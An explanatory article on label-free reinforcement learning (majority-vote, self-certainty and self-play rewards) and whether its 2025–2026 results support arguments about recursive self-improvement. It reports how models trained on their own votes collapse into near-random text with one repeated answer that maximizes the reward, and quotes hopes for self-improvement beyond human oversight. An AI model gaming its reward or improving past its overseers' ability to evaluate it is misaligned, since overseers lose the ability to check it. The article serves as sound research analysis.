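# What label-free reinforcement learning results imply for arguments about AI recursive self-improvement

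## The 2025 results and the argument built on them

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions whose answers the training program does not have. The program computes a reward from the model's own outputs, such as how often its answers agree or how confident it is in them. In 2025 several papers reported that this raised scores on mathematics problems, in some cases about as much as training with an answer key. Some researchers and commentators connected the results with recursive self-improvement, a much older idea of a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems and each improved system is better at making the next improvement.

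### Training with and without an answer key

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict huge amounts of text, mostly written by people. To answer a question, the model draws one token after another at random according to these probabilities, so the same question asked twice can get different answers.

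Reinforcement learning makes use of that variation. The training program samples several answers to a question from the model, gives each one a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. The model doesn't need to be shown a good solution, but it must sometimes produce one itself.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards from an automatic checker. In mathematics, the checker is usually a few lines of code that compare the model's final answer with a label, the correct answer somebody worked out beforehand, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against tests. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) credits RLVR's success in mathematics to correctness being a free reward that scales,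 and names DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, as the system that scaled up RLVR.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to each question, then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

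Labels are expensive, and unsolved problems have none. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) criticize reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the expense, since mathematics needs experts to write the solutions and code needs thorough test suites. Label-free training removes the need for reference answers, but it still depends on a good deal of human work, because people wrote the questions and the text the model was pretrained on.

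### Majority vote as the reward

Voting was not new in 2025. Researchers had known since 2022 that drawing many answers and keeping the most common one makes a model more accurate, and some had fine-tuned models on the answers that won. In April 2025 Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, put the vote inside a reinforcement learning loop, which they named Test-Time Reinforcement Learning. One pass over a question goes like this:

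1. Draw 64 answers from the current model (32 for the MATH-500 benchmark).
2. Extract the final answer from each and find the most frequent one, *y*. It serves as the label, even if it has far fewer than half the votes.
3. Give each extracted answer *ŷᵢ* the reward R(*ŷᵢ*, *y*) = 1 if *ŷᵢ* = *y*, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model with GRPO on 16 of the answers, then go on with the updated model, whose answers produce the next votes.

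The rest is ordinary RLVR with the majority vote in place of the true label. The worry is that the majority may be wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

Zuo and colleagues answer that a wrong label still produces many right rewards. Suppose the true answer is 12, and of sixteen sampled answers, five are 10, two are 12 and nine are scattered over other wrong values. The vote picks 10. The nine scattered answers get a reward of 0, as they would have if graded against the true answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, a hard competition set, the initial vote found the true answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given, because the model's errors were scattered. The 92% slightly overstates how well the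 method works, though, because on a question like the one above, only wrong answers earn a positive reward.

"Test-time" in the name means that the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. The best-known results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter math model. Zuo and colleagues give different figures in their NeurIPS slides and in the June 2025 version of the paper.

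| Benchmark | NeurIPS slides: before → after | June 2025 paper: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 → 43.3 | 12.9 → 40.2 |
| AMC | 38.6 → 67.5 | 35.6 → 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 50.6 → 84.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |

The figures on the slides match the first version of the paper, which scored one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most probable token. The June version averages over 16 sampled answers. The relative gain on AIME is therefore 159% on the slides but 211% in the NeurIPS abstract of *TTRL*, though the gain is about 27 points in both. The averaged figures are more reliable because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The code repository, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), lists three further runs that ended at 43.3, 43.3 and 46.7.

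Two comparisons drew more attention to the paper than its raw scores did. Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers, an unfair advantage because MATH-500 was also the test, and the label-free run followed nearly the same curve. They also found that the trained model's single answers were, on average, more accurate than the original model's *majority* answers, which might have been expected to set the upper limit because the model had no other source of labels. The gains also carried over to benchmarks on which the model had not trained. In the first version of the paper, however, two models did not improve on AIME. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 3.3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 20.0, which Zuo and colleagues attributed to limited capacity.

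### Confidence as the reward

Zhao and colleagues dropped the vote as well. Their method, Intuitor, rewards an answer for the confidence with which the model produced it. The measure is *self-certainty*. At each step of an answer the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If all tokens are equally likely, the model has no idea what comes next, and self-certainty is zero. The further the probabilities are from that flat spread, the higher it is. The score of an answer is the average over its tokens:

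Self-certainty(o | q) = (1/|o|) · Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ), where KL(U ‖ pᵢ) = −(1/|V|) · Σⱼ log(|V| · pᵢ(j))

Here q is the question, o is the answer and |o| is its length in tokens. V is the vocabulary, U is the uniform distribution over it, and pᵢ(j) is the probability that the model gives to token j at step i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 0.5/0.5 split scores 0, a 0.9/0.1 split scores about 0.51, and a 0.99/0.01 split scores about 1.61. The formula does not measure whether the answer is true, so Intuitor relies on models' tendency to be less confident on questions they get wrong.

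GRPO then uses these scores in place of the ones and zeros, with a small penalty for drifting far from the original model. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset in three ways: with labels, with a TTRL-style vote, and with self-certainty. Unlike in the main TTRL runs, they tested the models on questions outside the training set, so the comparison with labels is cleaner. Test scores are percentages.

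| Benchmark | Before | Labels | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Zhao and colleagues say in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper that Intuitor matches label-based GRPO on mathematics, but their table shows a weaker result, and in the body they report that it does slightly worse overall. On the two mathematics sets, training on self-certainty produced about three quarters of the gain from training on labels, while training on the vote produced nearly all of it. On code, surprisingly, the model trained on its own confidence scored well above the one trained on correct answers, though neither had seen a programming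 task in this training.

### What recursive self-improvement means

Neither method is obviously recursive self-improvement. Whether they count depends on the definition, and people use the term very loosely. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects about three dozen later formulations. They include two from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in 2026 distinguished a "maximalist" sense, in which an AI system can design its own successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity starts to compound.

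In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the different ways people use the term "recursive self-improvement". Everyone agrees that it involves feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Some people count any such feedback, while others require full autonomy or faster-than-exponential growth. The researchers stopped using the term in a technical sense.

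The language-model researcher Nathan Lambert has one of the more demanding definitions, and it is the most useful here because it comes apart into conditions. According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in Lambert's newsletter, recursive self-improvement requires that:

- the loop is closed, so that models can keep improving themselves and producing further models;
- the loop amplifies itself, so that the next models bring bigger improvements than the current ones;
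- the loop keeps running without losing efficiency to friction.

Economists have put the amplifying condition into symbols. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write A for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level), Ȧ for the speed at which A rises, and C for the capabilities of AI systems. An elasticity ε(Y, X) is the percentage change in Y when X rises by one percent. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress in A speeds up by itself only if

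ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is often negative because the easy ideas are found first. The product is the loop through AI, where better algorithms make more capable models and those models find new algorithms faster. If the sum is below one, progress slows down even though each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a closed loop does not prove that an explosion will follow.

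TTRL and Intuitor only partly fit this picture. Each round changes the model's weights but leaves the training method as people designed it. The model gets better at answering questions, and any effect on Ȧ would require a further step. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the field's "self-" vocabulary hides differences of this kind. They separate bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the improvement process. Label-free training falls somewhere between the two because the rule for computing the reward is fixed, but the model whose outputs go into it keeps changing.

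### The optimistic argument

The developers of these methods had large hopes for them. Zuo and colleagues describe TTRL as "self-evolution" and write of "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets". Zhao and colleagues anticipate models with "superhuman capabilities that become difficult for humans to evaluate directly". Such models would have to improve using some internal signal, because nobody could grade their work. Their paper ends with the prospect of self-improvement beyond the limits of human oversight.

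No single source sets out the whole route from these experiments to recursive self-improvement. The following is a reconstruction, in four premises.

1. **Models improve without labels about as much as with them.** Zuo and colleagues assert this for majority voting and Zhao and colleagues for self-certainty, both on mathematics. The question of *when* it holds was still open in October 2026, when *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which sets out to explain why vote-based rewards track verified ones, called it unsettled.
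2. **The gain is new ability.** Zuo and colleagues come closest to saying so, with their finding that the trained model passes the "upper limit" of the original one. Zhao and colleagues lean the other way and speak of unlocking "latent capabilities".
3. **The improved model gives itself a better signal for the next round.** This is Zuo and colleagues' explanation of why TTRL works as well as it does: a better model casts more accurate votes, and more accurate votes train a better model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which studies nearly the same majority-vote loop, treats it as a question to test, and such training can also collapse.
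4. **This carries over from mathematics to AI research and other work.** Zuo and colleagues list scientific discovery as future work, and Zhao and colleagues foresee agents that acquire skills in new domains by themselves. The specific step to AI research comes from the older tradition of Good and his successors.

If only premise 1 holds, the result is cheaper training. Adding premises 2 and 3 would give a model that keeps improving at mathematics on its own, and premise 4 is needed to get from that to AI that builds better AI. Lambert doubts this last step because it is a big leap from models improving at some tasks to models improving at building themselves. Lambert expects "lossy" self-improvement, which is real but closer to linear than exponential.

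In February 2025, two months before TTRL, the blogger Tim Kellogg raised a doubt about premise 2 in *Recursive Improvement*, asking whether majority-vote self-training was the AI singularity or "just benchmark saturation". The experiments in his post match those in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). In that paper, models generated problems slightly harder than those they had trained on, then trained on the answers that at least four out of five models agreed on, without any reinforcement learning. In multiplication, each round let the models handle numbers one digit longer, and with an accelerated schedule they reached perfect accuracy on multiplying two ten-digit numbers after 19 rounds.

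Kellogg was impressed but still expected the gains to saturate. The method needs problems that have clear answers and get harder in small steps, as most benchmarks do, so Kellogg expected benchmark scores to rise sharply and the progress to look "insane". But the method only works on behaviour that has already emerged, so in Kellogg's view self-training can max out an ability that the model first acquired some other way.

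## Whether label-free gains are new ability and whether they can compound

Kellogg's suspicion that self-training only maxes out abilities a model already has gained support within months, from an experiment in which the reward contained no information at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model behind TTRL's best-known results, with GRPO and randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, against 29.1 with the true answers. An earlier version of the abstract, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in a review of seven papers of this kind, gives gains for six different rewards:

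| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 28.8 |
| The majority answer | 26.5 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.6 |
| The true answer, training on one problem only | 24.4 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 16.4 |

On this model, then, voting beat coin flips by only about five points.

### Why random rewards work on Qwen

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement has to come from the algorithm and the model. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and it stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops at 0.012, while a token at 0.85 can rise to 1. Shao and colleagues show that this limit, called clipping, favours whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards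 are noise. Qwen2.5-Math models often write Python-like code in their solutions without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and in these models answers with code are more often correct. Llama3 and OLMo2 models have no equally useful habit to amplify, and they often did not improve.

The effect is also inconsistent. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, the model improved with one random seed and got worse with another. With two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, its score changed only when the rewards were true.

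This helps separate real learning from artefact. Self-Rewarded Training, the majority-vote method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used RLOO on the same Qwen model and at its peak still roughly doubled the average score on three competition sets outside the training data. At least part of that gain probably came from the votes. Voting also helps some models outside the Qwen family. The June 2025 version of TTRL reports a rise from 48.6 to 63.7 on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B.

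Lambert, who had a small part in the random-reward study, took it as a strong endorsement of elicitation, the theory that training after pretraining mostly extracts useful behaviour the model already has. But academic experiments use little computing power, and in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert expected much larger runs to teach new behaviour eventually. The essay quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who points out that reinforcement learning taught Go and chess programs things no human knew, "provided the RL signal is sufficiently clean". A model's own votes are a much less reliable signal than the result of a chess game.

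### Starting scores that were too low

Some of the reported gains may not be real. Chandak and colleagues compared the "before" scores in the seven papers, three of which use confidence as the reward, with Qwen's official figures and with standardized evaluations. Most of the papers had understated the starting scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly. In those cases, a better prompt, the recommended sampling temperature and more careful answer extraction would have raised the score as much as the training did.

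Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 64% on MATH-500 under a standardized evaluation, but the June version of TTRL reports a starting score of 46.7%. TTRL's final score of 83.4% is a gain of about 19 points over the standardized baseline, instead of 37. The 19-point figure may understate the gain, since the standardized evaluation could also raise the trained model's score.

TTRL's results by difficulty also suggest that the starting scores measure something other than mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Training shortened its answers to the easiest problems from about 2,300 tokens to about 600, with a limit of 3,072, and raised its accuracy on them to 71.2%. Much of that improvement probably came from the model learning to stop and state its answer. The gain was 45 points on the easiest level but 17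 on the hardest, a difference Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge.

The benchmarks are poor tests of new ability. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5's pretraining text may have contained benchmark problems. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reports that base models already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 if they get 1,024 tries at each problem.

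### The sharpening theorem

Several of TTRL's developers later helped to work out why intrinsic rewards would bring out old ability instead of adding new. He, Zuo and colleagues, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), start from the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one. The exact solution multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under a majority-vote reward, where r is 1 or 0, one full step takes a majority answer of probability p to

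p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). Suppose this factor is 2 and the model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.40, the correct answer with probability 0.35, and other wrong answers with a combined probability of 0.25.

| Round | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
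| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the answer that started at 0.40 had been correct, the same four rounds would have raised accuracy from 40% to 91%, which would look like a large gain in ability on a benchmark. In this example it is wrong, and training reduces the chance that eight samples include the correct answer from 97% to 34%.

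He et al. prove that p converges to 1 under the idealized conditions that the majority answer stays the same throughout and every round makes progress. The numbers above are also calculated for full steps, while real training takes only partial steps. The theorem treats one problem at a time, so it leaves out any effect that training on one problem has on others.

The first two conditions held up well in a check on four MATH-500 problems with 1,024 samples per round. The majority answer never changed, and its share grew from 7–15% to over 98% in 50 steps. The proof doesn't cover every intrinsic reward. He et al. sketch an extension to several confidence measures, but Intuitor's self-certainty would need a separate analysis.

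Ordinary runs draw far fewer samples, which makes the vote noisier. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two errors. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a different answer may win by chance in a small sample. If the wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, the correct answer would still win many eight-sample votes, so luck in the early rounds could decide which answer comes to dominate. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, and intervening before the correct answer disappears.

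He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, using a separate run for each problem and rewarding answers to which the model gave high probability. They then checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only raised the probability of an answer that was already right or already wrong. Of the other three runs, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

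### Collapse

On large problem sets, the outcome is worse than sharpening. Self-Rewarded Training on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, at first kept pace with training on true labels. Its score peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true labels eventually reached, and then collapsed. By the end, the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes a majority-vote reward, because identical answers always agree.

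He et al. tried to prevent collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for drift and the number of samples for five different intrinsic rewards. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and with the most stable combination they found, it collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO problems.

Larger models did not collapse later, as Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B. This is some evidence against premise 3, that a better model should give itself better rewards. The timing does seem to reflect what a model learned in earlier training, since across seven models, the ones that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true labels.

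Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The one-problem theorem can't explain this difference, but *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Because all problems share the same parameters, training on one slightly shifts the answers to the others. With enough problems, a small shift in a common direction reinforces itself until every question gets the same answer.

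In Ding's mathematical model, λ measures how strongly the problems affect one another, and the critical number of problems is proportional to 1/λ², apart from a logarithmic correction. Halving λ therefore raises the critical number about fourfold. Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

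TTRL's stability on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fits this account. But a stable run soon stops learning, because GRPO and RLOO provide no training signal on a question once all the model's answers to it agree. Self-Rewarded Training saturated quickly on AIME 2024, apparently for this reason. The gain therefore levels off on a small problem set and reverses on a large one, so it doesn't compound in either case.

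### Beating the starting model's own votes

The best evidence on the other side is that, after TTRL, a model's single answers beat the original model's majority vote. Under the theorem they could only match it. He and colleagues measured the accuracy of the original vote with 1,024 samples per problem. It was 37.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for the 7B model. After TTRL, single answers averaged 48.9% and 68.1%. (He and colleagues label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained scores are the ones Zuo and colleagues give for AMC.)

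He and colleagues conclude that TTRL enables a model to solve a broader range of problems, which fits poorly with their main argument. Zuo and colleagues also found that single-answer and majority accuracy rose together during training. The model was therefore giving itself better labels, so premise 3 held at least for a while.

It is less clear that the better labels improved the model much. One experiment in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* used fixed labels, taken from the original model's majority votes. The results were comparable to those with constantly updated votes, and training was more stable. If the gains came from a better model producing better votes to train on, updated votes should have led to clearly better results.

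A model may improve beyond its initial majority answers through transfer between problems, which the theorem leaves out. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems for which its most confident answers were mostly wrong. Training reinforced the errors, yet the model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. In a larger test, they trained on 32 problems for which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answers on the training problems were all still wrong, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

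These runs show that wrong votes needn't ruin a model, and that the one-problem theorem underestimates transfer. But wrong answers can hardly have taught the model new mathematics, and on the two problems that flipped, its most confident answers had mostly been right when it trained on them directly. This again looks like elicitation, which could raise a model's accuracy well above that of its initial votes without giving it anything to build on in later rounds.

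### Curricula, novelty and weak models

Choosing easier problems is another way to keep the votes reliable. When Self-Rewarded Training used only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the model kept improving for three passes and reached about the level of training on the whole set with true labels. Picking the problems with the largest majorities worked too, so the selection didn't need labels. A later version of the paper trains a model on a curriculum of increasingly difficult synthetic tasks. Of all the replies, this comes closest to compounding, because what the model learns at one level can make its votes at the next level more accurate. But like the multiplication experiments that impressed Kellogg, it depends on a supply of suitably graded problems.

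Theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion even for training with better feedback. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that train on their own outputs after a reward has verified them. A better model gets more outputs accepted, so it has more data for the next round. This sustains improvement for a time, but the gains eventually saturate. Label-free training has the same loop without the verification.

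Other methods change the reward. EVOL-RL (2025) keeps the majority vote but adds a novelty reward for answers with unusual reasoning. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole spread of a model's answers and penalizes overconfidence and low agreement. Such changes can slow the narrowing, so that the model keeps producing a correct minority answer for longer, but they don't add any outside information about which answer is correct.

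Weak models are the hardest test for premise 3, and the basic methods fail it. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, ran the same training on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, with these results on MATH-500:

| Model size | Before | Labels | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
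| 7 billion parameters | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

The 7B model did almost as well without labels as with them, which supports premise 1 for a model that is already competent. The 0.5B model's score fell to zero under majority voting. Roy and colleagues found that, early in training, this model often produced batches of samples with no correct answer. Zuo and colleagues had suggested that lucky hits might even make a weaker model's rewards more accurate, but such a batch contains nothing worth reinforcing, however accurate the rewards are.

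The 0.5B model reached 32.8, close to the result with labels, with training that started with easy problems, added synthetic ones of known difficulty, and skipped every question on which no two answers agreed. So even a weak model can improve without labels if it starts on problems it can sometimes solve. A much larger model is in the same position as the 0.5B model when it faces problems it hardly ever gets right, and new ability would show on those problems.

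## Absolute Zero and self-play that keeps an external checker

Well-graded problems helped in several of these experiments, but somebody had to supply them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Intuitor, had the model write its own. *Absolute Zero* drops both the answer key and the human-written questions that TTRL still uses, but it keeps a checker outside the model. This checker is a Python interpreter, which runs code to determine the right answer.

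### One round of training

A single model plays two roles under different prompts. As the proposer it invents tasks, and as the solver it attempts them. Take the small program f(x) = x² + 1. One round goes like this:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks, with an instruction to produce something different, and writes a program and an input, say f and 3.
2. Python runs f(3) and gets 10. The training program keeps the task only if the code returns a value without an error, avoids a list of risky packages, and gives the same output on a second run.
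3. The solver sees the task with one part missing and tries to fill it in.
4. Python checks the answer, and the training program updates the model on the rewards for both roles.

The 10 comes from Python, so a mistake that all the model's samples share can't become the label, as it can in a majority vote. Depending on the missing part, there are three types of task:

| Task | The solver sees | It must produce | Python accepts |
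|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | f and the input 3 | the output | 10 |
| Abduction | f and the output 10 | an input | 3 or −3, since both give 10 |
| Induction | the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 5, and a short description | a program | any program that is also right on hidden pairs, such as 4 → 17 |

The hidden pairs are there because many programs fit the visible ones. For example, 3x − 1 also turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 5, but it turns 4 into 11.

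The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and loses 0.5 for a wrong one or 1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward falls to 0.125 for a task the solver gets right 7 times out of 8, and to zero for an impossible one. The formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, to tasks the solver gets right only once in 8 attempts, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, old tasks bring less reward and the proposer has to find harder ones, which is how the loop would compound, if it compounds at all.

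### Results

Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
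| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7B coder model scored 50.4, 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. On mathematics alone, several models trained on curated mathematics outperformed it, averaging up to 45.8.

The rise in mathematics is still surprising, because the self-play tasks were all about code. Models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Some of the rise is probably elicitation. The 14B coder model started below the smaller 7B one from the same series in mathematics, which is odd and suggests that the starting scores understate what these models could already do. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also trained the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 39.8 to 46.8 overall,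 about the same as the 46.7 scored by Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Matching that score without any training problems is impressive, but conventional training had already brought the model to that level.

Larger coder models gained more, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues call an encouraging sign for scaling. On tests resembling the training tasks, the 3B model levelled off, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps. This trend covers only three sizes from one model family. Llama's small gain is probably due more to the model than to self-play, since training on curated mathematics raised the same model's score by only 4.5 points.

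When Zhao, Wu and colleagues rewarded only the solver and prompted the model for new tasks, the ordinary 7B model still scored 45.4. Learning to pose better problems therefore accounts for 1.4 of the 7 points it gained with full training. Removing the induction tasks lowered the score by 3 points, as did no longer showing the proposer earlier tasks.

### What "zero data" leaves in place

The "zero" means that the researchers supplied no training problems, apart from one example program that returns its input unchanged. They say the model could have started without it. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, however, and this affected the outcome. The 7B coder model started 3.6 points behind the ordinary one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

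People also chose Python, the three types of task, the validity checks and the reward formulas, and none of these change during training. The checks restrict what the model can practise on, for instance by excluding programs with random output because their answers are hard to verify. The model changes its own curriculum but can't change the standard it has to meet, so in the terms of Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, this is closer to bounded self-refinement than to open-ended recursive self-improvement.

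### R-Zero and the two jobs of the executor

R-Zero, another system from 2025, also drops the executor. It trains a Challenger and a Solver that start from the same base model. The Challenger learns to pose problems at the edge of the Solver's competence, and the Solver's majority answer serves as the label. R-Zero is in effect TTRL with self-written questions. Its questions can go beyond what Python can check, but nothing in the loop can correct an error that most of the samples share.

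*R-Diverse* (2026), which proposes a remedy, says that this kind of training is often unsustainable and may collapse after early gains. Part of the problem is that the questions can be less varied than they seem. They may differ within a batch but recur in later batches, or differ in wording but exercise the same reasoning skill.

The executor in Absolute Zero filters the proposed tasks and grades the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) switched off these two functions separately while training Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs. In the runs below, the proposer's reward always used Python's answers. The model's accuracy before training was about 14%.

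| Python filters the tasks | The solver's reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | matching the true output | 71% |
| Yes | agreeing with its other samples | 67% |
| No | matching the true output | 0.2% |
| No | agreeing with its other samples | 0.2% |

When a filter removed programs whose output varies from one run to the next, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. Without the filter, these programs filled the task pool, and training failed even with true rewards. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable.

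That conclusion depends partly on the use of Python. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language in which a program can have only one output. Without the filter, true rewards left accuracy close to its initial 53%, while agreement rewards lowered it to 38%. So the reward does matter once the questions are sound. The Python runs are still encouraging for label-free training, because checking that a question has a definite answer is often much easier than knowing the answer.

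The filter can also admit some invalid programs without accuracy collapsing. In runs where neither role's reward used Python's answers, accuracy was 65% when the filter admitted 20% of the invalid programs, but 0.4% when it admitted 40%. A warning sign appeared at a much lower rate. With only 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's self-assigned reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly changed.

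### An argument on LessWrong

On 11 May 2025, the user alapmi posted *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In the post, whose title refers to DeepMind's self-taught Go and chess program, alapmi asked how to keep a learner pointed in the right direction when it designs its own tasks. One commenter wrote that the design "could bootstrap its way to superintelligence" and asked for any argument why it could not become arbitrarily intelligent. The next day, Matrice Jacobine (2025) posted a link to the paper on the forum, in *Absolute Zero*.

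Another commenter questioned the value of the self-written tasks, since training on one or two repeated questions had given nearly the same results as training on thousands. The direct reply discussed the limits of reinforcement learning itself and cited *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. Andrew Zhao and three other researchers worked on both that paper and Absolute Zero.

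Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on true rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up or overtook them at large k. This held in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and at sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The base models could solve many problems that the trained ones could not, while the reverse was true of very few problems. To rule out lucky guesses, they required code to pass every unit test, and they checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand.

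Both results can hold at once. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256). Training that lifts the 1% to 90% is very useful, but it raises pass@256 only from 92% to nearly 100%.

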